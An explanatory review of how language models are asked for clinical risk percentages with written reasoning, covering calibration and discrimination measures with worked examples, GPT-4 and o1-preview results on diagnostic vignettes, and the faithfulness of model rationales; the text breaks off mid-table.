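# Asking language models for a clinical risk percentage with written reasoning: calibration, discrimination and whether the reasoning explains the number

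## What the model is asked for and how its number is scored

A large language model is a computer program that learns from very large amounts of text to predict which words come next. Given a patient's record and a question, it can write out clinical reasoning that ends in a percentage, such as a 20% risk of dying in hospital or a 70% chance of pneumonia. Until recently, numerical risks in medicine came mostly from formulas that statisticians had fitted to patients whose outcomes they already knew, with a separate formula for each outcome. A language model takes the record in ordinary words, gives a number for almost any outcome a doctor names, and adds a written explanation, called the rationale. Judging whether the number is good and judging whether the rationale accounts for it require different evidence.

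In an invented example, a doctor gives the model a summary of a 71-year-old woman who came into intensive care last night with pneumonia. Her blood pressure is 94/52, her lactate is 3.1 mmol/L, and her creatinine is 1.6 mg/dL, up from 0.9 last month. She is alert and needs six litres of oxygen a minute. The doctor adds, "Weigh the findings for and against survival, then give the probability that she will die during this hospital stay." The model replies that the low blood pressure and raised lactate suggest a failing circulation, that the creatinine points to kidney injury, and that her alertness and moderate oxygen needs count in her favour. It ends with "Probability of death in hospital: 20%."

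Real prompts look much like this. *Role-Specialized Mixture-of-Agents with Open-Weight LLMs for Clinical Prediction* (2026) reproduces one. The prompt asks for risk factors and protective factors, then for probabilities of mortality and survival that must add up to exactly 1.00. It also tells the model that death is rare.

### What the percentage refers to

The woman's 20% is a forecast, because nobody knows yet whether she will die. If the doctor had asked how likely it was that she had a blood clot in her lung, the number would have been about something already true or false, which a scan could settle. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) uses the standard terms, prognostic for the first kind of number and diagnostic for the second. Doctors often want the diagnostic number before they order a test, as a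 "pre-test probability" that they revise once they have the result. *Uncertainty estimation in diagnosis generation from large language models* (Gao, Myers and colleagues, 2025) points out that a suggestion of pneumonia means something very different to a clinician at 20% than at 90%.

Risk percentages for a diagnosis and for death in hospital are scored with the same arithmetic, but a diagnosis is harder to score because someone has to judge whether the patient had the condition. Death in hospital needs no such judgement. Gao and colleagues relied on expert physicians who read the charts of 660 patients and decided which of them had sepsis, an abnormal heart rhythm or heart failure.

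A percentage can also describe the model's confidence in its answer instead of the patient's risk. Suppose the doctor asks, "Will she die, yes or no, and how confident are you?" A model that puts her risk at 20% should reply "No, 80% confident." For a man whose risk is 80%, it should reply "Yes, 80% confident." Sorting patients by confidence would rank these two equally, despite their different risks. With only two outcomes, the risk can be recovered by subtracting the confidence from 100% whenever the answer is No. This doesn't work with several possible diagnoses, because 60% confidence in pneumonia doesn't show how the other 40% is divided among the alternatives. *Calibrating Verbalized Probabilities for Large Language Models* (Wang, Szarvas and colleagues, 2024) therefore asked models for a probability for every category.

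*Evaluating language models as risk scores* (Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2024) centres on a deeper difference, between questions with one right answer and outcomes that the available information doesn't determine. A model that knows its medicine should be close to 100% sure of the answer to an examination question. But the woman's record doesn't settle whether she will die. If a fifth of patients with the same entries in their charts die, 20% is the best estimate available, however much medicine the forecaster knows. A model can do very well on examinations without ever having to express this kind of uncertainty, so well-calibrated confidence there is weak evidence that its stated risks are well calibrated.

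### Where the number comes from

The simplest way to get a risk percentage is to take it from the model's reply, as Gao and colleagues did when they asked "How likely is it for the patient to have" a given condition. This is called a verbalised probability. It works with any style of prompt and any model, including commercial models that return only text, but it is coarse. Gu, Desai and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Medical Predictions of Large Language Models*, found that models usually rounded to the nearest ten per cent. Jang, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *TRIAGE*, counted the different values that two freely available models gave for the risk of death in 3,228 intensive care patients, with reasoning switched off. The larger model, gpt-oss-120b, used 55 values, and the seven most common covered 75.3% of the patients. Qwen3-14B used 37, and the seven most common covered 86.5%. When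 patients have the same value, a doctor cannot use it to decide which of them to see first.

A finer number lies underneath the text. At each step a language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next, and the software picks one of them. If the prompt forces the reply to begin with Yes or No, the probabilities of those two tokens yield an implicit probability of the outcome. Say the model gives 0.12 to Yes and 0.48 to No, and spreads the remaining 0.40 over other openings. Rescaling the pair so that they sum to one gives 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.48) = 0.20. Researchers usually start one step further back, from the raw scores ("logits") that the model computes for each token, and apply the same rescaling:

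P(Yes) = exp(score of Yes) / [exp(score of Yes) + exp(score of No)]

On the same 3,228 patients, the implicit probabilities of gpt-oss-120b took 1,375 distinct values. But these probabilities are often unavailable. Gu and colleagues note that Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude did not return token probabilities to outside users at the time of their paper, and that once a model reasons in writing, the deciding token no longer has a fixed position where a program can find it.

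Anyone without access to the token probabilities can run the same prompt many times and count how often the model predicts death. Models normally generate text partly at random, so repeated runs on one record can end in different verdicts. If 2 runs in 10 predict death, the sampled frequency is 20%. Ten runs allow only eleven possible values, and the result depends heavily on chance. If the model would predict death for a patient in 20% of runs in the long run, there is roughly an 11% chance that none of ten runs will do so (0.8^10). Jang and colleagues found that the sampled frequency needed around 30 runs per patient to become better than gpt-oss-120b's verbalised number at picking out the patients who died, and the computation required rises in proportion to the number of runs.

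Sampled frequency also has a conceptual problem. For a patient with a 20% risk of death, survival is the better guess, so a perfectly consistent model would predict it every time, giving a sampled frequency of 0% for death. The frequency matches the risk only if the model happens to predict death as often as such patients die.

These sources can contradict one another within a single model. In *Implicit Probabilistic Reasoning Does Not Reflect Explicit Answers in Large Language Models*, Mondal, Dolamic and colleagues (2024) gave Llama-3.3-70B statistics on burnout, anxiety and depression among hospital staff, then introduced a healthcare worker, Sam. On a multiple-choice question about how likely Sam was to have anxiety, the model put 99.96% of its probability on the correct option, 11%. In a second version, the model continued a conversation about Sam based on the same statistics. It favoured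 anxiety as the most likely condition, citing its prevalence as the highest, but then calculated 14.56% for burnout and 10.54% for anxiety.

Which source is better depends on whether the aim is ranking or calibration, so a result for one can't be assumed to hold for the other. Gu and colleagues compared verbalised and implicit probabilities for six open models on five medical datasets, measuring confidence in answers rather than risk. The implicit probabilities almost always separated right answers from wrong ones better. Cruz and colleagues tested models on uncertain real outcomes, such as whether a person in the US census survey earned more than $50,000. For instruction-tuned models, which are trained further to follow requests, asking for a number in words gave percentages that matched actual outcomes much better than the token probabilities did, but ranked cases slightly less well.

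### Why predicting text does not guarantee correct risks

In its basic training, a language model learns which words tend to follow which, but no step compares a percentage with what later happened to a patient. *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* argues that this training leaves models sensitive to the statistics of word sequences on the internet. Gao and colleagues apply this point to medicine, noting that a language model produces a distribution over words, not over clinical outcomes. "20%" may be a likely way to finish a paragraph about a sick woman with pneumonia because people write such paragraphs that way, but it may not match the death rate on a particular ward.

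*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) makes a serious argument that text prediction should produce some calibrated probabilities as a by-product. Suppose a model puts 70% of its probability on one answer to each of a set of questions, and those answers are right only 60% of the time. The model could lower its training error by moving a little probability away from its top answer whenever that answer has 70%. Training should remove any mistake that is this easy to correct. The correction is easy, though, only if the model has some estimate of what its answer will be before it writes the first word. In the paper's experiments, models trained only to predict text ("base" models) were calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, meaning that the share of sampled responses giving an answer matched how often that answer was right. The match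 broke down after instruction tuning with reinforcement learning, and also when base models reasoned step by step.

This argument gives little assurance about a clinical percentage. It covers how often the model gives each answer, not a figure that it writes out. The match also failed with instruction tuning and with long reasoning, and the models that doctors use are instruction-tuned and often reason at length. The argument also depends on the test questions resembling a reasonable share of the training text. Trivia questions presumably do, but intensive care charts linked to their outcomes probably don't, because privacy rules restrict access to most of them.

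The census experiments of Cruz and colleagues suggest that calibration depends on the subject of the question. Across 17 models, the token probabilities ranked people well but were far from the true frequencies. Instruction-tuned models gave answers that were too extreme, as Nakkiran and colleagues would expect, while base models overstated the uncertainty. Base models had done well on trivia, and a likely reason for the difference is that a stranger's income, like a patient's survival, would not be in the training data.

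Reading more would still leave two obstacles. First, Cruz and colleagues observe that one set of risk scores cannot in general be right for different populations at once, so their prompts named the population. If 20% of patients with the invented woman's record die at one hospital and 10% at another, a reply of 20% is correct at the first and twice the true risk at the second. Second, a developer cannot simply train the model on the right percentages because, as Jang and colleagues note, patient data record whether someone died or survived, not the probability. A model trained to give those outcomes as its target numbers would learn to state only extreme percentages.

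### One hundred patients

A small example illustrates the standard measures. In a cohort of 100 patients, 10 die in hospital. The model gives a 60% risk of death for 20 of the patients and a 20% risk for the other 80.

| Stated risk | Patients | Died | Survived | Observed risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20 | 8 | 12 | 40% |
| 20% | 80 | 2 | 78 | 2.5% |
| Mean 28% | 100 | 10 | 90 | 10% |

Discrimination is the ability to give higher numbers to patients who have the outcome than to those who do not. Its usual measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who died had a higher number than a randomly chosen survivor, with a tie counting as half. There are 10 × 90 = 900 such pairs here. In 8 × 78 = 624 of them, the patient who died had 60% and the survivor 20%, which is the right order. In 2 × 12 = 24, the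 order is wrong. The other 252 pairs are ties, and there are so many because the model used only two numbers. An AUROC of 0.5 would be guessing and 1 would be perfect. Here it is (624 + 126) / 900 = 0.83, which is at least as high as that of many published risk scores.

Calibration is agreement between the stated risks and what happens. It is poor here because the mean stated risk is (20 × 0.60 + 80 × 0.20) / 100 = 28%, whereas 10 of the 100 patients (10%) died.

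To calculate the expected calibration error (ECE), the analyst groups patients with similar stated risks, takes the absolute gap between stated and observed risk in each group, and averages the gaps weighted by group size. The 60% group is off by 0.20 and the 20% group by 0.175, so the ECE is 0.20 × 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.175 = 0.18. This equals the gap between the mean stated risk of 28% and the overall observed risk of 10% only because the stated risk is too high in both groups. If it were too high in one group and too low in the other, the mean stated risk could match the overall observed risk even with a large ECE. Van Calster and colleagues warn that the ECE also depends on how the analyst groups the patients.

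Papers on language models often use another version of the ECE, which can hide the kind of error that matters in a hospital. Wang and colleagues' formula, for instance, compares the model's confidence in its chosen label with how often that label is right. If 60% of patients die in a group with a stated risk of 70%, and 20% die in an equally large group with a stated risk of 30%, every stated risk is ten percentage points too high and the ECE for risk is 0.10. But the model is 70% confident in its label in both groups, because it predicts death in the first and survival in the second. Both groups therefore fall in the same confidence band. The labels are right 60% and 80% of the time, which averages to 70% and matches the model's confidence, so the ECE for confidence is zero.

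The Brier score combines ranking and calibration in one figure. It codes death as 1 and survival as 0, takes the difference between the stated risk and the outcome for each patient, squares it, and averages. Low is good. In the cohort:

- The 8 deaths at 60% contribute 8 × 0.4² = 1.28.
- The 12 survivors at 60% contribute 12 × 0.6² = 4.32.
- The 2 deaths at 20% contribute 2 × 0.8² = 1.28.
- The 78 survivors at 20% contribute 78 × 0.2² = 3.12.

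The total is 10.00, and dividing by 100 patients gives a score of 0.100. This score is hard to interpret on its own because it depends on the base rate, meaning how common the outcome is. It is more useful to compare it with the score of a forecaster who ignores the charts and gives every patient the base rate. Stating 10% for all 100 patients scores (10 × 0.9² + 90 × 0.1²) / 100 = 0.090, so the model does worse than this forecaster despite its respectable AUROC.

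The next table adds a third forecast, which keeps the model's two groups but relabels them with the risks that were actually observed.

| Forecast | Mean risk | AUROC | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model: 60% or 20% | 28% | 0.83 | 0.18 | 0.100 |
| 10% for everyone | 10% | 0.50 | 0 | 0.090 |
| Relabelled: 40% or 2.5% | 10% | 0.83 | 0 | 0.068 |

The relabelling makes the results look slightly better than they should, since it uses the outcomes of the same patients. It still shows that the model ranked the patients usefully but gave them the wrong percentages. AUROC cannot detect this error because it depends only on the order of the numbers. Van Calster and colleagues illustrate this with a model for ovarian cancer. If all its risks are divided by 100, even a woman almost certain to have cancer appears safe, but the AUROC stays the same. The constant 10% forecast has the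 opposite problem, since it is perfectly calibrated over the cohort but useless for deciding whom to watch.

Wrong percentages matter once somebody acts on them. If a hospital sends a specialist team to every patient whose risk is above 15%, the model's numbers send it to all 100 patients, 80 of whom have a real risk of about 1 in 40. The relabelled numbers send it to 20. (Net benefit is a measure that weighs such useful and needless interventions against each other.)

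*Variable-aware representation, not relation typing, explains the performance of an event-graph model* (2026) reports a similar case with real data. It describes a conventional trained model, not a language model, that predicts deaths in intensive care. The training balanced deaths against survivals as if the two were equally common, and the model's raw risks were too high. On patients from a separate American database, its Brier score was 0.174, compared with 0.105 for a constant forecast. Recalibration, which passes the risks through a correction formula fitted to known outcomes, lowered the model's score to 0.088.

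Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, give an example of a model that ranked patients slightly better than another but was a worse guide to treatment. They compare two British formulas for ten-year cardiovascular risk, QRISK2 and a version of the Framingham score, which had AUROCs of 0.771 and 0.776 in 2 million patients. QRISK2 was well calibrated, but Framingham overestimated risk. If treatment started at a 20% risk, QRISK2 would have selected 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74, and Framingham 206.

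### Too high, or too bunched together

An ECE of 0.18 gives the size of the error but not its direction. Medical statisticians therefore report two more figures, the calibration intercept and the calibration slope.

The intercept is the amount by which every patient's predicted risk would have to shift for the average to match the observed death rate. The shift is the same for every patient and is made on the scale of log-odds, where odds are the chance of dying divided by the chance of surviving. Using this scale keeps every risk between 0 and 100%. The ideal intercept is 0; the model overestimates risk if the intercept is negative and underestimates it if positive. In the cohort the intercept is about −1.41, which amounts to dividing every patient's odds by roughly four. This lowers a predicted risk of 60% to 27%, one of 20% to 6%, and the average to 10%.

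The average is now right, but the risks for the two groups don't match the observed 40% and 2.5%. The slope detects this second fault by measuring whether the risks are spread out by the right amount. Its ideal value is 1. A slope below 1 means the risks are too extreme, with the high ones too high and the low ones too low, and a slope above 1 means they are too close together. The model gave its high-risk group odds of dying six times those of the low-risk group, when the real ratio was 26. The slope is calculated on the logarithmic scale, so it is log 26 / log 6, or 1.82. The model ranked the two groups correctly, but its original risks were too high overall and too close together.

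The opposite pattern, in which predictions are too extreme, is common in models that have fitted chance patterns in their training data. Van Calster and colleagues (2019) describe a formula for coronary artery disease that other researchers tested on 4,888 patients in Innsbruck. Its intercept was −1.04 and its slope was 0.63, meaning that its predicted risks were too high overall and too spread out. The intercept of −1.41 for the 100 patients was calculated with the slope held at 1, which is how Van Calster and colleagues (2024) define the calibration intercept. Fitting the intercept and slope together would give −1.14 for the same patients, so the choice of method affects comparisons between papers.

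Good values on all these measures do not guarantee that the number is right for each patient. If 40% of the patients given a risk of 40% die, the group may still include some whose risk was 10% and others whose risk was 70%. Van Calster and colleagues (2019) call a model that is correct for every combination of patient characteristics "utopic". A test can reasonably show only that, among patients given the same percentage, about that percentage have the outcome.

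### A convincing rationale and a faithful one

None of these measures assesses the written reasoning. Researchers distinguish an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing it is to a reader, from its faithfulness, which is how far it reflects what produced the output. Kamalov (2026), in *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis*, takes this distinction from the computer scientists Jacovi and Goldberg and describes a clinical setting in which plausibility and faithfulness differ. A trained model estimated the chance that a patient's mild cognitive impairment would become Alzheimer's disease within three years, and language models turned its output into reports for clinicians. Many patients in such a clinic have not had the expensive tests, including the brain scan that detects amyloid protein deposits.

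Suppose a report attributes a patient's high risk to a positive amyloid scan that the patient never had. The explanation would be plausible to a neurologist, since amyloid is a recognised sign of the disease, but unfaithful, because no scan result can have contributed to the estimate. The risk itself might still be correct. When Kamalov gave the models no special instructions, the open-weight ones, which anyone can download, acknowledged the missing tests in only 48% of cases.

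A well-written rationale is a poor guide to whether a prediction is reliable. Jang and colleagues had gpt-oss-120b assess one intensive care patient ten times. In one run the model cited only signs of deterioration and predicted death, and in another it cited only signs of recovery and predicted survival. Each rationale made sense on its own, and a doctor who saw only one would not have known that the model had also predicted the opposite.

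The order in which the model writes the number and the rationale also matters. A rationale written after the number cannot have produced it. In the experiment by Mondal and colleagues, Llama chose the correct option, 11%, and then wrote the calculation underneath. A rationale written first can influence the percentage because the model processes that text before giving the number, but not every finding in the rationale necessarily has an effect. The invented reply cited a lactate of 3.1, for example, but it might have been 20% with a normal lactate too. Changing the lactate value and asking again would test this.

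A rationale can be faithful even when the estimate is bad. If the lactate raised the woman's stated risk far too much, a rationale that names the lactate correctly identifies what caused the error.

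## Five diagnostic vignettes: models and clinicians estimate disease before and after a test

When a test result comes back, the estimated chance of disease should usually change, and probability theory fixes by how much. Morgan, Pineles and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing*, checked whether American clinicians make that change correctly. In 2018 and 2019 they gave a paper questionnaire to doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in primary care, and 553 people answered every question. Just over half were residents, who are doctors still in specialist training. There were five cases:

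- **Pneumonia.** A 35-year-old smoker has had a productive cough, fever and worsening breathlessness for five days, with faint breath sounds low on the right. The test is a chest X-ray.
- **Breast cancer.** A 45-year-old woman with no symptoms or particular risk factors comes for her annual visit. The test is a mammogram.
- **Cardiac ischaemia** (too little blood reaching the heart muscle). A 43-year-old woman has atypical chest pain, a normal ECG and no risk factors. The test is an exercise stress test.
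- **Urinary tract infection.** A 65-year-old man, seen for osteoarthritis, mentions foul-smelling urine but no pain or difficulty urinating. The test is a urine culture.
- **A hypothetical test.** The disease affects 1 person in 1,000. The test detects everyone who has it, but also comes back positive in 5% of those who don't.

For each of the four patients, respondents estimated the chance of disease before the test, after a positive result and after a negative one. For the hypothetical test, they estimated only the chance after each result.

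The patients were invented, so they had no outcomes to compare with the answers. Morgan and colleagues instead took the frequency of each disease and the accuracy of each test from published research, and a panel of physicians agreed on a reference range for every answer. The clinicians' median estimate was above that range on every question. One participant said that doctors don't practice medicine by estimating probabilities.

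Overestimates like these can put a patient above the "treatment threshold", the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality's term for the probability of disease at which a doctor begins treatment. The threshold varies with the disease, the treatment and the patient's tolerance of risk. After a positive stress test, 78% of respondents would have treated the woman with chest pain for ischaemia, although her chance of having it was at most 11%, based on the evidence.

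### GPT-4 answers the same questions

In *Artificial Intelligence vs Clinician Performance in Estimating Probabilities of Diagnoses*, Rodman, Buckley and colleagues (2023) ran each of the five cases 100 times through GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, with a prompt designed to make it give specific numbers. Before a test, GPT-4's average error was smaller than the clinicians' for all four patients, and after a negative result it was smaller in all five cases. After a positive result, GPT-4 did better in two cases (breast cancer and the hypothetical test), about equally well in two, and worse in one.

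The table gives figures for three of the cases. Brackets show the interquartile range (the middle half of the answers), and the last two columns show the mean error in percentage points.

| Case and stage | Reference | GPT-4 median | Clinicians' median | GPT-4 error | Clinicians' error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia, before test | 25–42% | 72% (69–78) | 80% (75–90) | 39.5 | 47.3 |
| after positive | 46–65% | 95% (92–95) | 95% (90–100) | 38.5 | 38.4 |
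| after negative | 10–19% | 25% (20–30) | 50% (30–80) | 10.7 | 39.5 |
| Ischaemia, before test | 1–4% | 3% (2–5) | 10% (5–20) | 1.3 | 11.8 |
| after positive | 2–11% | 69% (65–70) | 70% (50–90) | 56.5 | 56.2 |
| after negative | 0.4–3% | 5% (3–6) | 5% (1–10) | 4.0 | 8.6 |
| Urinary infection, before test | 0–1% | 26% (20–30) | 20% (10–50) | 26.2 | 32.2 |
| after positive | 0–8% | 90% (90–95) | 80% (30–95) | 87.8 | 62.2 |
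| after negative | 0–0.1% | 5% (5–10) | 5% (0–10) | 7.3 | 11.8 |

In the first row for the urinary infection, GPT-4's median of 26% is further from the truth than the clinicians' 20%, yet its mean error is smaller because its answers are less spread out. Suppose the true figure is 0.5% and five clinicians say 5%, 10%, 20%, 50% and 75%. Their median is 20%, but the two highest answers raise the mean error to 31.5 points. If five runs of a model give 20%, 25%, 26%, 30% and 30%, the median is worse but the mean error is only 25.7 points. Rodman and colleagues think GPT-4's narrower spread probably explains its advantage in such cases.

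Mean error is a reasonable measure for a patient who will see one clinician, chosen more or less at random. It's less informative about what clinicians know as a group, since the 553 answers came from different people and the 100 runs came from one model. A narrow spread also doesn't show that the answers are right. After the positive stress test, half of GPT-4's answers lay between 65% and 70%, but the reference range ended at 11%.

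### How far a result should move the estimate

Bayes' rule gives the correct change, and it is simplest in odds, here the chance of disease divided by the chance of no disease.

odds after the test = odds before the test × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio measures how strongly a test result counts as evidence for or against disease. For a positive result, it is the share of people with the disease who test positive (the sensitivity) divided by the share of people without the disease who test positive. For a negative result, it is the share of people with the disease who test negative divided by the share of people without the disease who test negative. A ratio above 1 raises the odds of disease, a ratio below 1 lowers them, and a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged.

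The hypothetical test has a positive likelihood ratio of 1.00 / 0.05 = 20, which is strong evidence. But the odds of disease start at 1 to 999, so a positive result raises them only to 20 to 999, a probability of 2%. Of 1,000 people tested, one has the disease and tests positive, and about 50 healthy people also test positive, which gives the same 2%. The median answer was 95% among the clinicians and also among 414 family physicians in Istanbul, according to *Family physicians overestimate diagnosis probabilities regardless of the test results*. GPT-4 answered 2% almost every time.

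It did much worse when it had to supply the numbers itself. In the ischaemia case its medians went from 3% before the stress test to 69% after a positive one:

- 3% is odds of 0.03 / 0.97 = 0.031.
- 69% is odds of 0.69 / 0.31 = 2.23.
- The implied likelihood ratio is 2.23 / 0.031, or about 72.

The midpoints of the reference ranges, 2.5% and 6.5%, imply a likelihood ratio of about 3. In the published studies that Morgan and colleagues used, the ratio is only 2.03 to 2.65 because many healthy people have abnormal stress tests. If GPT-4 had applied even the higher of those figures to its own pre-test estimate of 3%, it would have reached 7.6%, well inside the reference range.

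The clinicians' estimate rose from 10% before the test to 70% after it. The model's estimate was much better than theirs before the test, but afterwards it was wrong by almost the same amount and in the same direction. Perhaps people write roughly 70% for a patient with a positive stress test whatever the patient's risk was beforehand, though the experiment can't confirm that.

GPT-4's median estimate of the chance of disease rose from 3% before a stress test to 5% after a negative result. We can tell this is wrong without consulting the medical literature. The chance of disease before a test is an average of the chances after a positive and after a negative result, weighted by how likely each result is, so it must lie between them. GPT-4's 3% is below both its 5% after a negative result and its 69% after a positive one.

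The ratio of 72 is only illustrative, because the medians before and after the test may not come from the same run. It also depends on rounding, since with one more decimal place the medians are 2.5% and 68.7% and the ratio is 86. For the clinicians, Morgan and colleagues used a better method, calculating a ratio for each person and then taking the median. This gave 21 for the stress test, the same as the ratio of the clinicians' medians, but 44 for the mammogram, where the ratio of medians is 19. A discrepancy of that size is too small to explain GPT-4's ratio of 72.

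### Right answers from two wrong steps

Working through the other cases in odds casts doubt on GPT-4's apparent strength after negative results. It put the chance of pneumonia at 72% before the X-ray, about twice the reference figure. A negative X-ray has a likelihood ratio of 0.33, which should have lowered the estimate to 46%. GPT-4 lowered it to 25%, not far above the reference range of 10–19%. This excessive adjustment offset most of the initial error. The clinicians' adjustment, from 80% to 50%, was closer to correct, but their mean error was almost four times as large as GPT-4's.

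The positive mammogram case is similar. GPT-4 estimated the risk at 1.4% before the test, above the reference range of 0.2–0.3%, and at 7.8% after it, within the reference range of 3–9%. A correct update from 1.4% would have given at least 16%. So a small error after a test does not show that the model weighed the test properly, and it might be far off for a patient whose starting risk it happened to get right, as it was for the woman with chest pain.

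The urinary case asked for the probability of a urinary tract infection in a man with no symptoms of one. If bacteria grow from his urine, he has asymptomatic bacteriuria, the presence of bacteria without an infection that needs a diagnosis, so the reference probability of infection stays below 9% even after a positive culture. Some clinicians noticed this. A quarter of the clinicians answered 30% or less after the positive culture, whereas GPT-4 almost always answered 90–95%. Rodman and colleagues attribute the model's answers to its accepting the diagnosis named in the question. That is plausible, but they did not rerun the case with neutral wording to see if the number fell. If they are right, the problem would extend beyond this vignette, because a doctor who asks for the probability of a disease has to name the disease.

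### Whether a reasoning model did better

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, a model that generates lengthy reasoning before it answers. Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2024), in *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, gave it the same cases, again 100 times each. The four patients require twelve estimates, and o1-preview had a smaller mean error than GPT-4 on ten of them. The twelve errors added up to 191 points for o1-preview and 278 for GPT-4.

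More than half of that improvement came from a single estimate. After the positive stress test, o1-preview's median was 10.9%, just inside the reference range, and its mean error was 5.7 points, compared with 56.5 for GPT-4. The other gains were modest. o1-preview still estimated a 70% chance of pneumonia before the X-ray and a 90% chance of infection after a positive culture in the man with foul-smelling urine. Clinicians did better than both models on that last estimate.

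The likelihood ratios implied by the medians show whether o1-preview had become better at weighing tests in general. In the table, the clinicians' figures are medians of individual ratios and the models' are ratios of medians, so the same caveat applies as before.

| Positive result | Published ratio | Clinicians | GPT-4 | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stress test | 2.03–2.65 | 21 | 86 | 2.3 |
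| Mammogram | 13–33 | 44 | 6 | 10 |
| Chest X-ray | 2.57 | 4.8 | 7.4 | 8.0 |
| Urine culture | 9 | 9 | 26 | 51 |

Its update was almost exactly right for the stress test. Compared with GPT-4's updates, its updates were somewhat better for the mammogram, no better for the X-ray and less accurate for the culture. It seems more likely that the model had learned that stress tests are unreliable in low-risk women than that it generally applies Bayes' rule.

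The journal version, *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026), appeared in *Science* in April. It describes o1-preview as performing similarly to GPT-4 on these cases and "modestly outperforming" it overall, which is fair. Neither version can show how much of the difference is due to reasoning, since the two models also differ in their training. Running one model with its reasoning switched on and off would be a cleaner comparison. Both research teams scored only the numbers on these cases, so nobody knows whether the models' written reasoning mentioned a test's accuracy or, when it did, whether the percentage followed from it.

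### What five cases can support

Running each case 100 times measures how consistently a model answers the same question, but the evidence still covers only four patients and one arithmetic problem. The vignettes have no outcomes, so they cannot be used to calculate an AUROC or a calibration slope. Their test results are also simpler than real ones. A mammogram in the survey is either positive or negative, whereas a radiologist may report anything from a smooth, probably harmless density to a mass with the spiky edges typical of cancer.

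The reference ranges after testing come from applying Bayes' rule to the ranges before testing, so they also depend on the panel's initial estimates. For example, a 25–42% chance of pneumonia and a likelihood ratio of 2.57 give a range of 46–65%. If the panel set the initial chance too low for a feverish smoker with abnormal breath sounds, all three pneumonia figures are too low. Morgan and colleagues recruited the comparison group through group practices and residency programmes in seven states and Washington, DC, and the respondents' median age was 32, although Brodeur and colleagues call the group nationally representative. The respondents also worked without reference books or calculators.

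The survey came out in 2021, so the models' training data may have included its cases. The models evidently had not memorised all the answers, or they would not have put pneumonia at 70%. But versions of the hypothetical question have circulated in medical journals since 1978, so GPT-4's perfect score on it is weak evidence that it can reason with unfamiliar numbers.

Both models are now old, and nobody appears to have published results for a newer one on these five vignettes, so a current model's estimate may differ from GPT-4's 69%. Recent work has moved to larger sets of cases. In *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment*, Zeng and Zhang (2026) used the records of 2,000 intensive care patients to ask models for the risk that each would need a ventilator within 24 hours. In one experiment, they gave Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, its own earlier estimate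 and new breathing measurements altered to look better or worse. A strong deterioration raised its estimate by 45 points on average, but a matching improvement lowered it by only 26.

Part of that gap is unavoidable, since a risk of 20% can rise by 80 points but fall by only 20. When Zeng and Zhang allowed for the room available in each direction, the model still reacted more to worsening than to improvement when the changes were moderate or strong, though slightly less when they were subtle. Some asymmetry might even be correct, because equal changes in a measurement need not be equally strong evidence. In a second experiment, the researchers kept the current measurements the same and replaced the earlier estimate with a number they chose. Changing that number from 10% to 90% moved the model's new estimate by 26 points. This shift is harder to justify, because Bayes' rule gives weight to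 a starting estimate only if it carries information about the patient, and this one carried none.

Synthetic records can provide a known true probability for each patient, which real records lack. *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) uses 10,000 artificial patients generated from a Bayesian network, a model that specifies how likely each symptom is given each condition. A program can compute the exact chance that a patient has pneumonia or a cold from the recorded symptoms and health conditions, while the language model has to estimate it from a written clinical note. The evaluation set has 500 such patients. Their probabilities are exact only for the artificial population, so a language model could score worse if it used the real frequencies of these illnesses.

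## Medical examination questions: confidence in an answer is not a patient's risk

Most research on the confidence of medical language models uses examination questions, largely because they are easy to mark. A program can check thousands of replies against an answer key, and researchers don't have to apply for access to patient records or wait for patient outcomes. *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026) names six studies that tested confidence methods on medical data. Four used questions, and two, including one by Gao and colleagues, used hospital records.

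Studies of confidence in exam answers and studies of patient risk both use AUROC, ECE and the Brier score, but they score confidence against whether the answer was right and risk against whether the patient had the outcome. An AUROC for confidence is therefore the chance that a right answer was given higher confidence than a wrong one. It does not measure how well a model ranks patients who had the outcome above those who did not.

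Suppose a model gives 50 patients an 80% risk of death and another 50 a 20% risk. If 40 of the first group and 10 of the second die, these risks are perfectly calibrated and have an AUROC of 0.80. If the doctor instead asks whether each patient will die and how confident the model is in its answer, it should answer yes for the first group and no for the second, with 80% confidence each time. It is right about 80 of the 100 patients, so its confidence is also perfectly calibrated. But the confidence has an AUROC of only 0.5 for separating right answers from wrong ones, because it is the same for every answer. A model can therefore rank patients well by risk even when its confidence doesn't help identify its wrong answers.

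Calibration on examinations also depends heavily on accuracy. A model that always states 95% confidence has a calibration error of 35 percentage points if it gets 60% of the questions right, and none if it gets 95% right. The more accurate model has learned more medicine but is no better at telling which of its answers are wrong. The same habit could harm patients if the model is asked for their risk, because their outcomes are uncertain however much medicine it has learned.

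### Stated confidence and the probability of the chosen letter

In *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* (2025), Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues put 2,522 US medical licensing examination questions to nine models in 2024. The prompt asked for the letter of the correct answer and a confidence from 0 to 100, with no other comment. The researchers also recorded the token probability of the letter each model chose.

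Typical stated confidence ranged from 90 for Llama 3.1-70b to 100 for GPT-3.5, but accuracy ranged from 56.5% for Phi-3-Mini, the smallest model, to 89% for GPT-4o. The table shows how well the two measures separated right answers from wrong ones in five of the models. The researchers also found the cut-off on each measure that best separated right from wrong answers, and the table gives the share of each above it.

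| Model | AUROC, stated confidence | Right / wrong answers above cut-off | AUROC, letter probability | Right / wrong answers above cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.70 | 66% / 26% | 0.87 | 79% / 13% |
| GPT-4 | 0.61 | 70% / 51% | 0.82 | 71% / 17% |
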